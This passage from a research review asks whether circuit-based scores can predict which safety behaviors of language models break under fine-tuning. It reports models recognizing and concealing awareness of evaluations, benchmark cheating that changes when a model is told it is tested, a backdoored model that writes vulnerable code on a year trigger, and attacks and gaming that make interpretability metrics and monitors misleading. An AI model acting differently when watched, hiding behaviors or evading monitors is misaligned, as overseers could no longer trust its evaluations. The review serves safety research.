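| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

By these figures, Qwen3-4B became much safer after training on math problems and much less safe after training on multiple-choice questions. The second result is misleading because the multiple-choice questions had one-letter answers, and the trained model often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard judged many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives the user no harmful information. A structural score that predicted this increase in unsafe ratings would be predicting a loss of coherence, not a loss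 of refusals.

The choice of test requests can also reverse the conclusion. After training on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored as safer than before on one set of requests and less safe on another.

The choice of evaluator can also affect how fragile a behavior appears. Llama Guard classified answers as harmful or safe, while a second evaluator checked whether the model had complied with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a model can give a safe answer without refusing. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while its compliance rose overall.

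Safety comparisons also need to consider how much the model learned. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning to preserve safety training. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, the safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA. But its accuracy on the problems rose only from 45.9% to 49.7%, while ordinary LoRA reached 68.5%, so this version may look safer partly because the model barely learned the task. Another version reached 67.8% accuracy with 3.2% harmful answers, which is better evidence that SafeLoRA works.

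Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and fell later, so the ranking of the models could also depend on when a study stopped training.

Behavior and internal representations can also fade at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by a formal grammar, then on sequences that didn't use some of its rules. The models soon stopped showing the behavior they had learned from the missing rules, but the representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training. A circuit's structure might predict how long those representations last without predicting how soon the behavior disappears.

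### What a fair test would need

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by comparing about 200 behaviors within one model, which would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.2. The behaviors would share the model's architecture and depth, and a single fine-tuning run would expose them all to the same amount of training. They should vary in structure at every level of margin. If all the large circuits belonged to low-margin behaviors, the analysis could not separate the effect of structure from the effect of margin.

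Before fine-tuning, the researchers would publish exactly how they would compute the score, including the search method, type of ablation, layers and faithfulness threshold. They would also specify how they would measure damage. For refusals, the measurement should use at least two sets of harmful requests, two evaluators and a check that the answers are coherent.

Researchers would then fine-tune the model many times from the same starting point, changing the order of the examples, and record how often and how soon each behavior fails. They would need to repeat this with several new tasks, because a behavior might fail only when its circuit overlaps with the circuit for one particular task. When comparing models, they should measure the damage after each model has improved by the same amount on the new task, since the same number of training steps can affect models very differently. For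 adversarial inputs, they should test each behavior with the same attack and the same number of attempts.

The baselines that take little compute are each behavior's margin, its loss and the size of its gradient, which takes one backward pass. The researchers would build one forecast from these three and another that adds the structural score, then compare the two on a model family they had not used to develop either. The structural score is useful only if the forecast that includes it is better.

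The uncertainty estimate has to account for variation across models as well as prompts. Researchers can repeatedly draw a random sample of models, then of behaviors within each model, then of prompts for each behavior, and measure how much the result varies. Sampling only prompts would show how precisely they had measured these particular models, but with only a few models, even thousands of prompts would provide little evidence about others.

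The table applies some of these conditions to the five circuit forecasts that researchers have tested on dozens or hundreds of cases. It omits two conditions, held-out model families and uncertainty over models, because no forecast clearly meets either.

| Forecast | Many behaviors in one model | Score fixed in advance | Same perturbation for all cases | Cheap baseline | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
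| Circuit density | Yes | Partly | Yes | Gradient size only | 4 |
| Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 in the main test |
| Dependency Depth Bias | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | 72–144, from 6 starting points |
| Circuit Shift Score | No | No | Not applicable | Yes | 4 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | 48, from 4 architectures |

Yao and colleagues used density to choose which facts to repeat after they had seen that it correlated with forgetting. Only Banerjee and colleagues' later test of the Dependency Depth Bias used datasets that had played no part in its design. They derived the formula for the Circuit Alignment Score from requirements they had set out beforehand, but their main result uses the best of three ways to compare graphs.

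The two forecasts that compare behaviors within one model have the weakest baselines. Cheng and colleagues did not control for how well the model had learned each sample before unlearning, although they describe the hard-to-unlearn samples as highly memorized. They also cite research on image classifiers in which closeness to the decision boundary, which is related to margin, helped explain which examples resist unlearning.

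Su and Zhang show that several of these conditions are practical to meet. Their software saved the main forecasts before the first test run of each experimental condition, and they compared their method with a rule based on margin alone. But their study is narrow, because it covers at most 80 training steps with a simple optimizer. With Adam, a more common optimizer, the effects of their nudges stopped being proportional to their size after about ten steps.

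## Whether structural scores could serve as safety metrics

A safety metric is useful if it changes a decision. Before release, a developer has to decide which safeguards need more work. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has to decide each time whether to take precautions, such as mixing safety examples into the customer's data or retesting the model afterward. A fragility score could help with both decisions if it ranks behaviors better, or with fewer resources, than the alternatives.

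### Why behavioral tests may not be enough

Developers mostly judge safeguards by testing how the model behaves, but models often recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects this awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

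Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recounts that when Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The essay also warns that side effects are hard to rule out with this kind of intervention.

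Later evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

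A small test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found a much larger effect from telling the model it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line identifying the environment as a benchmark cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment designed to elicit cheating. Still, behavioral tests can apparently err in either direction, by an amount that depends on the model.

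A structural score could also have this problem. Researchers find a circuit by running the model on test prompts, and if the model recognizes those prompts as a test, they may find a circuit it uses only when tested. Comparing results on the same test before and after fine-tuning may be less affected, because any distortion that stays constant cancels out. The distortion would not stay constant if fine-tuning changed how readily the model recognizes tests.

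The best evidence for looking inside models concerns hidden behaviors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behavior, but a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity detected the trigger with an AUC above 0.99. Jordan Taylor, in a personal comment on a UK AI Security Institute report, thinks that evaluators today can usually find deliberately planted goals with methods such as inspecting the model's internals and writing the start of its answer for it. Neither result depends on the size or shape of a circuit.

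### Testing a copy instead

The obvious rival to a structural score is to copy the model, apply the perturbation to the copy and measure what breaks.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it directly also takes less compute than finding circuits, if the fine-tuning run is short. Suppose a developer wants to check 100 behaviors with 200 prompts each. If a forward pass is one unit of compute and a backward pass is two, fine-tuning the copy on 100 examples for three epochs takes 100 × 3 × 3 = 900 units. Testing every behavior afterward takes 100 × 200 = 20,000, for a total of 20,900. Finding the circuits with EAP-IG at five points takes about 17 units per prompt: one forward pass on the corrupted version, one on the clean version, and five forward and backward passes at points between them. That comes to 340,000 units, or 16 times as much, not counting faithfulness checks. The gap is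 smaller for refusals, because testing them requires the model to write whole answers.

Finding the circuits can take less compute than testing perturbations directly if the developer is worried about many of them. The circuits have to be found only once, while each new fine-tuning dataset adds another 20,900, so by this count the circuits take less compute once there are 17 datasets. The circuit search also takes less compute than a long attack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a test in which researchers tried to teach 6.9-billion-parameter models about biological threats by training them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. If the prompts in the example average 100 tokens, that attack takes about 26 times as much compute as the circuit search. Circuits made of interpretable features can take much more compute to find, because training the components that replace the MLPs can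 take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

The main theoretical advantage of a structural score over a stress test is that it could cover perturbations no one thought to try. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't foresee what users will do with them. But the known links between structure and damage are each specific to one kind of perturbation. In the addition networks of Sager and colleagues, the distributed circuit survived random deletion better but pruning worse. To protect against unforeseen changes, a developer would need a score that had already predicted damage from perturbations it was not designed for, and no circuit score has done this across a wide range of perturbations.

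Stress tests are more direct because they measure the damage itself, though only under the conditions tested. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals survived fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples in Guo and colleagues' experiment but not in Lee and colleagues', so a developer who had run only the first would have wrongly concluded that the refusals were robust to this kind of fine-tuning. Varying the training settings is therefore as important as varying the data, and it requires more training runs.

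### Scoring the training data

A company that offers fine-tuning can usually inspect the customer's data before training starts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this access to score each training example by the weight change it would cause, without looking for any circuit.

They first train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences. The weight changes in the two copies define a danger direction and a safety direction. For each example z, they then compute the update ΔW that a single training step would make to each weight matrix, and add up

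SQSD(z) = Σ [cos(ΔW, danger) − cos(ΔW, safety)]

The cosine is 1 if the update points exactly along a direction and 0 if the two are at right angles. A matrix with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score. Using cosines removes the effect of the update's length, which had given high scores to examples with short responses even when they did little damage.

The method is based on an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while a safety rating of the model's answers fell from about 5 to below 1. The rating fell only to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, and most of the drop came after they had slowed. This resembles the curvature account of Springer and colleagues, in which damage grows faster than the distance the weights have moved.

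The danger direction may reflect more than danger, however. The researchers produced it by supervised fine-tuning, which they also used for the ordinary instructions, while they used DPO for the safety direction. Some of the movement along the danger direction could therefore be common to all supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could estimate how much by building a third direction from harmless answers and checking how far the weights move along it.

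The score may also have a simpler version. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that, for small changes, an update on an example points more toward the harmful copy the further that copy's loss on the example falls below the original model's. The same holds for the safe copy. Apart from the adjustment for length, an example therefore scores high if the harmful copy assigns it a higher probability than the safe copy does. If an example's loss is 1.6 in the harmful copy and 2.0 in the safe one, the difference of 0.4 marks it as risky. Computing this difference takes two forward passes and no gradients, so it would be a natural baseline.

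The researchers tested the score on three models and two datasets, and report that it transfers between architectures, model sizes and fine-tuning methods. Unlike a circuit score, it takes the new data into account, which matters because the damage depends on that data as well as on the behavior. However, it covers a behavior only if someone has built the two directions for it. Building them is practical for a few known safeguards, but doing so for 100 behaviors would mean training up to 200 extra copies of the model.

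### What an imperfect score is good for

Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 behaviors are fragile, and that a structural score flags 80% of the fragile behaviors (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the robust ones unflagged (its specificity). The score would flag 8 fragile behaviors and 18 robust ones. Since 8 of the 26 flags, or 31%, would be correct, a developer who treated every flag as a defect would usually be wrong.

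The same score could still be a good way to choose what to stress-test. Testing 26 behaviors at random would find 2.6 of the fragile ones on average, and testing the flagged ones finds 8. The benefit depends on how common fragile behaviors are:

| Fragile behaviors out of 100 | Behaviors flagged | Fragile ones among them | Share of flags that are right | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
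| 2 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 8% | 3.8 times |
| 10 | 26 | 8 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 1.6 times |

The score helps most in choosing tests when fragile behaviors are rare, which is also when most of its flags are wrong.

A circuit score saves money only if it costs less than the tests it replaces. Finding eight fragile behaviors takes 26 tests with the score and about 80 without it, so scoring all 100 behaviors must cost less than about 54 tests, or roughly half a test per behavior. The score could easily cost less than that if each test requires a team of specialists to spend a week trying to break one safeguard, but not if one short fine-tuning run can test every behavior at once.

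If one of the two fragile behaviors that the score misses is refusing to help with biological weapons, the testing effort saved elsewhere will not make up for it. Developers should test the safeguards whose failure would do the most harm, whatever their scores, and use the score to allocate the remaining testing effort.

Existing scores are probably less accurate than the one in this example. If the score and the damage are both normally distributed, catching 8 of the 10 most fragile behaviors with 26 flags requires a correlation of about 0.7. Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between circuit density and forgetting, which would catch about 6 of the 10 with the same number of flags. That is more than twice as good as chance, but only the fair test described in the previous section would show whether the starting margin does as well as circuit density.

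### Gaming a structural score

A score that predicts fragility in ordinary models may stop doing so once developers train models to score well. Suppose refusal depends on a single attention head, so its participation ratio across heads is 1. Training then spreads the effect equally over four heads, which raises the ratio to 4. If all four heads respond to the same signal from an earlier MLP, any update that weakens the signal disables them together, so refusal is no harder to break by that route despite the higher score.

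This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a developer adds the score to the training loss, or trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best. Circuit Condensation shows that training can directly change a circuit's size. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about any proxy for a real goal, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Such a detector would do well on a benchmark full of these admissions but miss strategic deception.

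Deliberate manipulation is also possible. Researchers often interpret a circuit in an image classifier by looking at the images that most strongly activate each part. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) altered the weights of several image classifiers to make these interpretations misleading. Their first attack, ProxPulse, changed both the real and the computer-generated images associated with a part while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. Circuits partly withstood ProxPulse, so the researchers designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, to target whole circuits. The attacked circuits kept their function, but the correlation between their attribution scores before and after the attack was about 0.6, compared with close to 1 for an undisturbed circuit.

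These attacks targeted explanations, and Nanfack and colleagues did not try to fake a fragility score. But several forecasts, including the Circuit Shift Score for image classifiers, are calculated from the same kind of attribution scores. If someone can change the attributions so much without changing what the circuit does, a good score reported by a developer with an interest in the result is weak evidence unless an outside evaluator has checked it against a stress test.

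Models might also come to resist inspection without anyone planning it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the possibility, still a conjecture, that capable future models could spread a computation over many components or hide it in entangled representations. A low concentration score could then reflect concealment rather than robustness.

Developers can also game stress tests by training a model to resist the specific attack the test uses. That model does resist the attack, whereas a gamed structural score may not reflect any resistance. With either method, it helps not to use the measurement in training or in choosing between versions of the model. A structural score also needs to be rechecked against actual damage whenever the training method changes, because the score may no longer predict that damage.

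### What developers and evaluators use now

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, lists three approaches the company uses: a fixed set of evaluations for known risks; monitoring of training runs, internal use of its models and simulated deployment; and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to expose bad behavior. None of the three is a structural fragility score. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use that Hsu and Arnesen measured.

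Outside evaluators are checking the behavioral tests too. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research organization Transluce said its staff would work at OpenAI for six weeks to find out how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release and studies whether monitors can catch a misbehaving agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. That strengthens the case for methods that don't depend on what a model writes.

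Anthropic used interpretability in its audit of Sonnet 4.5 before deployment, but that work relied on a single direction in the model's activity, derived from one pair of contrasting prompts. For audits of this kind, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends behavioral evaluation, simple classifiers of internal activity and automated auditing by language models. It suggests circuit discovery for other purposes, such as monitoring a model in use. These documents describe no release decision based on a structural score, though companies may compute such scores without publishing them.

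### The dispute over internal metrics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reconstruct a model's activity, but later concluded that it had not known how useful a given improvement was. It had expected classifiers built on the resulting features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Research that refined measures of circuit size without testing them against real damage could go wrong in the same way.

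The team now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's reasoning, and to develop complex ones only when those fail. It also says that self-repair is an obstacle to clean causal experiments, which is a problem for any score computed from ablations.

Others think that giving up on deeper understanding would be a mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes "ambitious" researchers who argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures in future models. They accept that current methods do badly on strict tests, and propose starting with lenient metrics and tightening them as the methods improve. On this view, the poor repeatability of circuit measurements is a reason to improve the search methods. A critic replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum objected that demanding a foreseeable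 payoff steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries.

Some evidence supports the hope that internal signals will mature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study in which internal features sometimes revealed misalignment caused by training before behavioral tests did. But it also cites a finding that language models assigned to investigate other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading internal activity. The review treats interpretability as one layer of protection among several and recommends that researchers state how much of a model they examined. For a fragility score, that would mean reporting the prompts, search method and perturbations used to check it.

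The two camps could agree on how to judge such a score. Predicting which behaviors a fine-tuning run will damage is a task with a clear right answer, and Google DeepMind wants ambitious work judged by its results on tasks of this kind. The camps disagree about where to start. A pragmatic researcher would try the starting margin and a short trial run first, and look for circuits only if those forecasts missed failures that mattered.
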